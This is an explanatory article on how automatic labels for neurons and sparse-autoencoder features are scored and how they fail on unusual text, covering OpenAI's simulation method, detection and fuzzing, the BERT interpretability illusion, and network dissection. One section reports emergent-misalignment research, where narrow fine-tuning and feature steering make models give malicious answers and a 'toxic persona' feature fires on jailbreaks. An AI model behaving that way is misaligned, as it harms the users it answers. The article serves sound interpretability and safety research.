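# How reliable automatic labels for neurons and learned features are on unusual inputs

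## How neurons and learned features are given labels

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another neural network respond to. These parts are often neurons, single units that each output one number, called an activation, for each piece of input. In a language model the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), so a passage of 64 tokens gives 64 activations per neuron. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation passes a threshold, often zero. The description, or label, is usually a phrase such as "legal terms and court case references". Researchers want labels because networks have far more neurons than people can inspect by hand, and because trustworthy labels might reveal things that a model's answers do not, such as biased heuristics or deception. But the language model writes each label from only a small sample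 of text, usually the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, and readers then take the label to apply to any text.

### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons don't fit a single label. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are *n* numbers, which define a point in an *n*-dimensional space. This space has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than *n* properties, each with its own direction, if the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up traces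 of the others. This interference is low when most properties are absent from most inputs. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and many of the overlapping directions have a component along that axis, so the neuron fires for unrelated reasons.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that they also appear when feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. In either case, the neuron is the wrong unit to label, and a direction would be better.

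A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for those directions. It takes the activations **x** of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the general form. An encoder turns the activations into features, and a decoder turns the features back into an approximation of the activations:

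$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_e\,\mathbf{x} + b_e)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + b_d$$

Here **x** has *n* entries and **f**(**x**) has *m*, with *m* much larger than *n*. The function σ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each of the *m* entries is a feature. The encoder computes how strongly the feature fires on the input, and the matching column of the decoder is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such networks by minimising

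$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

The first term punishes a poor reconstruction. The other punishes the total amount of firing, which pushes most features to zero on any one input, and α sets the balance between the two. (Their version ties the weights, so that the decoder matrix is the encoder matrix transposed.)

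The autoencoder returns numbered directions without labels, so someone still has to work out what each one responds to. According to *DECODE* (2026), SAEs typically learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features, studies inspect only around a hundred by hand, and no feature has a true label to check a proposed one against.

One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined by hand shows how much a short label can leave out. Its highest activations fall almost entirely on apostrophes, but at lower values it also fires on other punctuation. It does not fire on all apostrophes, since other features respond to the ones in "we'll", or in "don't" and "won't". "Apostrophes" is a fair label for the strongest examples, but it omits the other punctuation and includes apostrophes that the feature does not fire on.

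### OpenAI's procedure of 2023

The method behind most labels today comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues' *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published on 9 May 2023. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older and fairly small language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

1. The researchers run a large body of text through GPT-2 and record the neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the amount at 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, from the model's own training data.
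2. They pick the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. These are the top-activating examples. GPT-4, in the role of explainer, receives them as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4 then plays the simulator. It receives the label and some excerpts without activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
4. The researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations. The result is the simulation score.

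With *a* for the real activation on token *t* and *s* for the simulated one, the score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means the label didn't help predict it.

The score depends heavily on which excerpts go into step 3. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes (which gives the sample sizes as 50,000 texts and the top 20), explains that neurons fire so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any cases of firing. OpenAI therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes random excerpts with strongly activating ones. This score is higher, and it favours text like that used to produce the label. OpenAI also had a more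 demanding test, which replaces the real activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes, but it was too expensive to run widely.

OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI says means they account for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour according to GPT-4. The "vast majority" scored poorly, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. They improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its label based on how the neuron responded to them. Some newer labelling methods develop this step much further.

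A label can look good to human raters even when its simulation score is low. Lee and colleagues took neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35, had GPT-4 label them again with OpenAI's prompt, and got an average simulation score of 0.23. Five of the paper's authors rated labels for neurons of this kind against the activations shown in OpenAI's online viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced each label. They gave the labels from OpenAI's prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. Part of the gap may come from the use of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, as the simulator. Still, checking whether a label summarises the examples beside it is much easier than predicting activations on unseen text.

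SAE features generally score higher than neurons under the same procedure, but their scores vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one dictionary, taken in numerical order rather than picked for quality. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a label about the number 5 and some names scored 0.57. "Parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, slightly below what a label with no predictive value would score. On average, the features beat neurons and several other ways of choosing directions, but the margin shrank in later layers and was almost gone in the last.

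A high score does not show that the network uses the feature at all. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which some SAEs' directions had barely moved from their random starting points, yet these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a pipeline with tests that need less compute, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier, reasoning that an SAE feature fires on so little text that knowing when it fires matters more than knowing how strongly. Recall is then the share of firing texts that the label picks out, and precision is the share of the texts it picks out on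 which the feature fires.

In detection, a language model uses only a feature's label to pick out which of several whole passages make the feature fire. In the 2024 version, each feature is tested on fifty passages that make it fire, five from each tenth of its activation range, and twenty random passages that don't. The model judges five passages at a time. The widely used benchmark SAEBench includes a score of this type. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it as the fraction of held-out passages for which a judge model correctly guesses whether the feature fires.

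Fuzzing tests labels at the level of tokens. The scoring model receives a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether they are the tokens that fired. The 2024 recipe uses seventy firing passages, with tokens marked correctly in fifty and at random in twenty. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both.

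Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring labels for 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70b would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 in the form that works through most commercial interfaces. They also had people judge 81 labels over some 700 passages. Fuzzing correlated best with the human ratings (rank correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The cheaper methods are therefore about as good as simulation by this measure, though people who read a label beside a passage on which the feature fires mostly judge how well the label fits the examples.

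### A worked example: "stop" after "don't" or "won't"

EleutherAI illustrates precision and recall with a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad for this feature, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Bills and colleagues had already found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2, and Leo Gao, who found it, was also the first of them to notice that GPT-4's labels tended to be too broad. The texts and activations below are invented, with one number per text instead of one per token.

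| Invented text | Invented activation | "the word *stop*" predicts | "*stop* after *don't*" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| We don't stop here | 9 | fires | fires |
| Please don't stop | 8 | fires | fires |
| They won't stop | 7 | fires | silent |
| He won't stop talking | 6 | fires | silent |
| The bus stop is closed | 0 | fires | silent |
| Stop at the light | 0 | fires | silent |
| A full stop ends it | 0 | fires | silent |
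| I don't know | 0 | silent | silent |
| The soup was cold | 0 | silent | silent |
| Rain fell all night | 0 | silent | silent |

The broad label applies to all four firing texts, so its recall is 1, but it also applies to three silent ones, so its precision is 4/7. The narrow label applies to two firing texts and no silent ones, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/4. In a detection test on these ten texts, the broad label gets seven right and the narrow one eight. If a simulator predicts the same positive value wherever the label applies and zero elsewhere, the simulation score is 0.52 for the broad label and 0.73 for the narrow one. EleutherAI prefers balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and on silent texts, and both labels score 0.75 on it.

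If we replace the sentences about the bus stop, the traffic light and the full stop with three that do not contain the word "stop", the broad label gets ten out of ten in detection and 0.98 in simulation, while the narrow one stays at eight and 0.73. The feature and the labels are unchanged. This test is closer to real practice, because passages drawn at random seldom contain "stop". EleutherAI makes the same criticism more generally, saying that simulation favours recall and that randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak check on precision.

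Fuzzing does not help here, at least in the 2024 version, which uses only passages on which the feature fires. Suppose the test presents the four firing texts with "stop" correctly marked, then repeats two of them with another word marked. The broad label leads to the right answer in all six cases, and the narrow one in four, since it rejects "won't stop". In a generation test, a language model writes new sentences from a label to see whether they activate the feature. This would expose the broad label, because some of the sentences would be about bus stops. The narrow label would pass easily, because every "don't stop" sentence activates the feature and the model would be unlikely to write "won't stop". When EleutherAI ran this test on 300 labels, a significant fraction failed to produce sentences that activated the feature, though weak writing by the generating model could explain some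 of the failures.

The example also suggests how narrow labels arise. In the table, "don't stop" has the two highest values, so an explainer given only those examples would have no basis for mentioning "won't". Paulo and colleagues observed this on more than 500 real features. Labels written from the top examples were concise and good at excluding passages where the feature did not fire, but their accuracy dropped quickly on passages where it fired weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole range were more accurate on the weak passages but sometimes too vague to mean much.

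### Public directories of labels

Most people who use labels look them up rather than make them, most often on Neuronpedia, an open platform that Johnny Lin started in the summer of 2023 with OpenAI's data and code. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and was for a time a game in which players submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. By March 2025 the database held more than 50 million labels. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now also reports 8.6 million neurons in ten models, and its home page offers a search of 50 million features and similar directions by the meaning of their labels.

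The Neuronpedia page for feature 26,625 of an SAE for Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B is typical. It gives the label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", the explainer (GPT-4o mini), and the labelling method (OpenAI's 2023 method, adapted for newer models). The page also shows that its data come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total, from SlimPajama, a large public text collection. The feature fires on 0.041% of tokens, which is about 1,300 firings if the rate was measured on the same passages. A use of the feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would most likely not appear on the page.

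Labels also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia's page for *np_max-act-logits*, another labelling method, shows a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B that one model labelled "con" and another labelled "science/tech". Both models were given the same phrase, about a study population "non-consecutively included". The two labels imply different predictions about whether the feature activates on a news story about a confidence trick. Readers can check such a case themselves, since according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* anyone can test any feature live on custom text, vote on a label or add a new one. Only some labels have a score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a labelling model whose first round of training used Neuronpedia's default labels as examples, so any systematic errors in them could carry over to the labels it writes.

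### Three bodies of text, three kinds of failure

Whether an input is unusual depends on which collection of text it is compared with, and three collections affect a feature's label. The language model is trained on the first, and the SAE is trained on the model's activations on the second. The third is the probing dataset, which researchers run through the model to see when the feature fires, and the explainer reads passages from it. Neurons don't involve an SAE, so only the model's training data and the probing dataset matter for them. A Serbian sentence, for example, may be familiar to a multilingual model but absent from an English probing dataset.

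The text used to train an SAE can affect the features it learns. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE whose training text strongly links profession with gender. This SAE might not learn separate features for the two, so a feature labeled "nurses" might turn out to respond to women.

Paulo and colleagues tested what happens when the probing dataset differs from the SAE's training data. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,000 features that had been trained on different data. In passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training text, these shares fell to 1% and 15%. Using longer passages of RedPajama reduced the share that never fired to 5%, so part of the effect comes from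 passage length rather than content. In an SAE with 16,000 features, about 10% fired rarely on RedPajama. They suggest that larger SAEs learn more features specific to their training dataset. The average quality of the labels hardly depended on whether the probing dataset was the one used to train the SAE, but that average includes only features that fired often enough to receive a label.

A label can fail on new text in three ways. First, it may already be wrong on its original data, as "the word *stop*" is, and a stricter test on the same text would show this. Second, it may be right on that text while the feature behaves differently elsewhere. For example, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" might fit a web sample perfectly, but in song lyrics the feature also fires on "don't quit". No test on the web sample could find this, but a wider probing dataset could. Third, the label may be accurate,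 but the feature may not detect the concept someone wants to find in new data. Someone who wants to detect encouragement to continue might adopt this feature and find that it doesn't fire on "keep going" or the Spanish "no pares". Rewording the label won't fix this. That person needs a different feature or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a chosen concept.

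The last two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If the label had been "encouragement to continue", the feature's failure to activate on Spanish text could mean either that the label was too broad or that the feature was too narrow. The answer depends on whether the goal was to describe the feature or to find the concept.

Features sometimes continue to represent the same concept on inputs very different from their training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that SAE features trained only on text also worked on the model's activations for images, which are "dramatically" unlike anything in the SAE's training. The study calls this observation very preliminary and cautions against inferring much from it.

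When OpenAI announced its labels, it warned that "even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts", since a label describes a correlation between text and activation and leaves out the mechanism that produces the activation. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that a capital letter comes next, or it might be adding to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" fits both on ordinary prose. On text without capitals, or in a list of abbreviations, the two kinds of neuron would probably behave differently, and the label doesn't show which kind this one is. Labels for GPT-2 neurons can fail even before the text becomes unusual. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's labels for them and found even the best-scoring ones far from faithful. Paulo and colleagues prefer to describe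 some features by what they cause. They found one that makes Gemma produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of input. They also cite earlier arguments that causal evidence holds up better than correlation when the data changes.

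## A BERT neuron that seems to mean different things in different text collections

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, responds most strongly to different kinds of sentences in different text collections. In questions from the website Quora, its highest values fall on requests to explain songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, it peaks on sentences that begin with a date, such as one about Everton football club's plans for a stadium and another about an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber. In novels, it peaks on sentences about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. The label "questions about what songs mean" would fit the Quora sentences but not those from Wikipedia or the novels.

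Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, say that many other neurons behave like this one. A neuron's top sentences from one collection share a clear pattern, but its top sentences from another collection share a different pattern that is just as clear. They call this an interpretability illusion. All of the text is ordinary. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so the dated events and the coat pockets are unusual only by comparison with the Quora questions.

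### How the study worked

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT, without further training, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and a sample of online novels (198,085). BERT places a special "classification" token, CLS, in front of every input, and researchers often use the final-layer activations at that token as a summary of the whole sentence. This study used them too, which gave one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. A "neuron" in the study is one of the 768 positions in this vector, so it has one activation per sentence rather than one per token.

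They also tested random directions. If **x** is the vector for a sentence and **v** is a direction, the activation along that direction is the dot product

$$a_{\mathbf{v}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{768} v_i x_i$$

A neuron is the special case in which **v** has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

Six annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. A set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Any shared property counted as a pattern, including a common topic, a repeated phrase such as "coat of arms", or similar length. The table shows in how many sets both annotators found a pattern.

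| Set of ten sentences | Quora | Wikipedia (question answering) | Wikipedia (random) | Novels | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 3 of 5 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top for a random direction | 10 of 10 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 0 of 5 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns were also stronger in the top sentences, fitting an average of 6.8 out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in the random sets where annotators found a pattern.

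To measure how much the patterns changed, the researchers merged those that meant the same thing and counted the distinct patterns left for each neuron. The average was 2.5 across the four collections. The evidence on how often the pattern changes is weaker than the evidence that top sentences nearly always share one. The 25 neuron sets are split 5, 8, 6 and 6 across the collections, so the table does not show any neuron that annotators judged in all four, and it is hard to tell how many neurons the average is based on. One set could also contain several patterns. The researchers also didn't compare repeated samples from a single collection, which would show how much the patterns vary when only the sentences change.

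### Why one direction picks unrelated sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, sentences close together in this space tend to be similar, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. An invented example, in which two numbers represent each sentence, shows how the first two causes work together. The neuron is the first number. The diagonal direction, which adds the two numbers, stands in for a random direction.

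| Invented sentence | Collection | Position | Neuron | Diagonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does this song mean? | Questions | (5, 9) | 5 | 14 |
| What is this lyric about? | Questions | (5, 8) | 5 | 13 |
| Is Java hard to learn? | Questions | (2, 9) | 2 | 11 |
| How do I learn Java? | Questions | (2, 8) | 2 | 10 |
| On 9 June 1951 the bridge opened | Encyclopedia | (5, 2) | 5 | 7 |
| On 3 May 1940 the ship sank | Encyclopedia | (5, 1) | 5 | 6 |
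| The town has 4,018 residents | Encyclopedia | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| The village has 312 residents | Encyclopedia | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |

The two questions that activate the neuron most are about songs, and its top two encyclopedia sentences begin with dates, although all four activate it equally. Each pair looks coherent because its members are a distance of only 1 apart, while the song questions are at least 6 from the dated sentences. A label based on either collection would be wrong for the other.

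The diagonal direction picks the same two pairs, so it would get the same two labels. But ranking all eight sentences together along it puts the four questions first, so an explainer given only the top four would get no dates. This probably happens often in BERT. When the researchers compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. When the ranges don't overlap, the top ten for the combined text all come from one collection.

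The real collections lie in separate regions. They form distinct clusters when plotted, and a simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, based on its vector.

For the claim about neighbours, the researchers checked whether a direction's top sentences are about as close to each other as each one is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. They made a histogram of each set of similarities and divided the area that the two histograms share by the area that they cover together. With *p* and *q* for the heights of the two histograms in each bin *i*, the overlap is

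$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i, q_i)}$$

*L* is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but not at the usual 0.05 level in either Wikipedia collection. The researchers conclude that the patterns arise "primarily" from local geometry. That seems too strong for scores this close to zero, but resemblance between neighbours appears to contribute.

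Outliers also contribute to the illusion, at least on Quora. The 1% of questions that lie furthest from the others fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 neurons. It contains several quotation marks, as do the song questions for neuron 221. Neuron 221's apparent response to songs may therefore come partly from a few odd sentences that are extreme in many directions. The illusion persisted, though, when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of questions.

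Annotators varied a lot, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. In 11 of the 29 sets of random sentences, only one of the two annotators saw a pattern, and in four both did, so a single annotator found a pattern in random sentences about a third of the time. When an explainer model has to label every neuron, no second annotator checks its labels.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

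The study distinguishes three ways in which BERT's activation space could represent a concept:

- **Global:** sentences with the concept become more common along one direction, from any starting point in the space.
- **Dataset-level:** they become more common along a direction, but only in the region that one collection occupies.
- **Local:** they form a cluster, and no direction leads to steadily more of them.

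In the invented example, "songs" would be a dataset-level concept if the share of questions about songs rose steadily with the neuron's activation when the plane held many more questions. It would be a local concept if the song questions formed a single clump that happened to lie at the right-hand edge. "Quotation marks" could be a global concept if all four sentences at 5 contained them and none of the four at 2 did. It would then predict the neuron's activation in both collections, but a reader who noticed the songs and the dates might easily miss it.

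Bolukbasi and colleagues used word counts to look for such trends. For each neuron, they divided each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or steadily less common from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for 915 words and other tokens that are frequent in all four collections. By chance, a given word would show a steady trend 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups).

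In each of the four collections, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is still far above chance, which would produce a trend in all four less than once in ten million times. So global concepts exist, but most trends found in one collection do not hold in all of the others.

The tokens with the most trends were mainly punctuation and grammar. The quotation mark came first, with a trend along 125 of the 768 neurons, followed by "can" (120) and "is" (99). The annotators' patterns, however, were often topics, such as military conflict, school districts, relationship advice and flirtation. People may therefore seldom think to label what stays the same about a neuron across collections.

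Even a global concept can be hard to spot in a direction's top sentences, because each sentence involves several concepts and the direction may combine several too. If a direction mixes ten global concepts, its top ten sentences could contain one example of each, and a reader would see no pattern.

### How far the result extends

Random directions show the effect as strongly as neurons do, so it is hard to attribute the illusion to polysemantic neurons alone. It requires only clustered sentences and a direction along which to rank them. A clear pattern in a direction's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the direction has any role in the model, because random directions produce such patterns too.

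SAE features may be less vulnerable. BERT's 768 numbers for a sentence typically lie between −1 and 1, and a typical sentence's vector is as long as it would be if every number had magnitude 0.5. Most neurons in the study are therefore well away from zero on most sentences, and a neuron's top ten sentences are the end of a continuous range. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so the passages where it fires differ from the rest in some way. Its label may still be unstable, since a feature might fire for one reason in novels and for another in computer code.

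The study examined 25 neurons in one small model, using one vector per sentence. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion also occurs there. The researchers proposed repeating the work with activations for single tokens, with other language models and with images. Others have since tested image-model labels on different sets of pictures. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on SAE features, with separate top examples from several text collections and annotators who don't know which sets are random.

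Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their labels may avoid this problem. First, they labelled attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by looking at how the heads activate "next-token neurons". Each of these neurons pushes the model towards predicting one particular word, such as "go", and they expected it to do so in any context. Second, they took their text from the Pile, which mixes code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they counted came from at least two parts of the Pile, and 37 came from three to five.

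Neither reason is a test, because Neo and colleagues did not compare labels from different parts of the Pile. Ranking texts from the whole mixture can also leave out any part where the activations are lower, as happened with the diagonal direction in the example. The researchers accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Top examples from chat and web text, side by side

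The closest work on SAE features comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They started with the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after this training. They then added each feature's direction to the model's activations, a technique called steering, and kept the ten features that most strongly made the model misbehave.

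To label these features, they collected top examples separately from WebText (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (real conversations with chatbots). For the four strongest features, they describe the two sets as follows.

| Feature | Top web passages | Top chat passages |
|---|---|---|
| #10, "toxic persona" | Quotes from morally questionable characters | Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety rules) and the replies; passages that users flagged as offensive |
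| #89, "sarcastic advice" | Long descriptions of sarcastically bad advice | Sarcastic prompts; replies to instructions to be sarcastic |
| #31, "sarcasm/satire" | Sarcastic or satirical reported speech | Instructions to be sarcastic, and the replies |
| #55, "sarcasm in fiction" | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Sarcastic prompts; sarcastic role-play |

For every feature, the web and chat passages differ but are related, unlike the songs and dates of neuron 221. The web passages mostly describe or quote a kind of speech, while the chat passages contain requests for it or examples of it. A label based only on web text would be too narrow. "Sarcastic reported speech" doesn't cover an instruction to write an article sarcastically, and few people who read "quotes from morally questionable characters" would think of jailbreaks.

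The summaries may also make the sets look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues print three chat passages for #89. In two of them, an assistant deliberately gives the opposite of good advice, for instance about passwords, and the third contains a request for a toxic remark. "Deliberately bad advice" would fit these passages better than "sarcasm".

For #10, they also tested the broader label that the chat examples had suggested, and it held up on new text. They took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones from two other datasets, and had a language model pick out the jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play an unrestrained character. The feature's peak activation was higher on a random prompt of this type than on a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time.

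This comparison is a limited test of the illusion. For #10, the model changes along with the text, since the web examples come from GPT-4o before its chatbot training and the chat examples come from the finished version. Nobody measured how similar the two sets were or judged them blind. The features are also far from typical, because the researchers selected them for a strong and consistent effect on behaviour.

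OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes a sharper contrast in the same SAE. On web pages, the feature whose activation fell most after the bad training responds most to explanatory and instructional writing. In chats, it peaks on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, where it fires more strongly than any other feature. Someone with only the web label would be unlikely to predict this. OpenAI connects the two responses by interpreting the feature as the model's assistant persona. This interpretation is supported by steering, since answers became clear and practical when steered towards the feature and whimsical when steered away from it.

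*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) also collected chat and web examples, for SAEs of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but combined them to write the labels. Arditi and Chen ran each model on 500,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 500,000 from the Pile, and gave Claude the top eight examples from each to label a feature. Some of the labels read like two descriptions joined together. One feature detects "step-by-step procedural instructions" and activates particularly strongly on violent procedures presented as a villain's monologue. Arditi and Chen do not report how often the chat and web examples supported different descriptions. The features' pages on Neuronpedia display only the examples from the Pile, so a reader who checks a label there sees only half of the examples used to write it.

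In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reused these SAEs and two others, and found several of the same features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly the features that cause misalignment fire on them, and the top documents were largely stories about villains and domination. This fits the web examples for OpenAI's "toxic persona".

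They also used labels to choose features for steering. From the 200 features that changed most in each model and training domain, they picked about 30 per model whose labels sounded relevant, such as those about jailbreaks, manipulation or refusals. In the three models where they made the comparison, steering with the chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same pool. Labels that only reflected peculiarities of one text collection would not have helped them choose. Even so, only one in five of the chosen features caused misalignment.

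## Image-model labels when the picture set is changed or resampled

In image models, researchers can test a neuron's label across an entire picture set instead of relying on a reader's impression of ten examples. People first outline the part of each picture that shows a dog or a chair, and a computer then compares the outlines with the neuron's activity. This removes much of the guesswork that affected the BERT study, but the labels still depend on which pictures the set contains.

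### Matching neurons to marked regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Network Dissection*. They built a probing dataset, Broden, by merging five picture collections that were already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and scenes. Automatically added colour labels brought the total to 1,197 concepts to test.

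Bau and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron responds to the same pattern at every location in a picture, so it produces a grid of activations for each picture instead of a single number. They label a neuron *k* in four steps.

1. They run every picture through the network and find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
2. In each picture **x**, they enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and keep the region where the neuron exceeds that level. This region is the neuron's mask, *M<sub>k</sub>*(**x**).
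3. They compare the mask with the region *L<sub>c</sub>*(**x**) marked for each concept *c*.
4. They choose the concept that matches best, and accept it as a label if its score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

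Suppose a neuron responds to thin legs, whether they belong to a table or a horse. The legs make up 15% of any table or horse, and the neuron fires only on them. Two invented picture sets contain a million pixels each, so the neuron's mask covers 5,000 pixels in both.

| Invented set | Concept | Pixels marked | Marked pixels in the mask | Pixels in either region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | table | 30,000 | 4,500 | 30,500 | 0.148 |
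| Indoor | horse | 1,000 | 150 | 5,850 | 0.026 |
| Outdoor | table | 1,000 | 150 | 5,850 | 0.026 |
| Outdoor | horse | 30,000 | 4,500 | 30,500 | 0.148 |

The neuron gets the label "table" from the indoor set and "horse" from the outdoor set, although it responds the same way to tables and horses in both. "Leg" would be a better label, but the method can only choose it if someone has marked legs. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. A longer version of their paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), says the results depend on the vocabulary of concepts.

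*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. It is low partly because the mask covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of them can't score much above 0.1, even if the mask lies entirely inside the marked region. Bau and colleagues also found that other cut-offs changed how many neurons received labels, but not how networks ranked against one another. This is a good defence of the cut-off for comparing networks, which was their aim, but it gives less support to any single label that scores 0.05.

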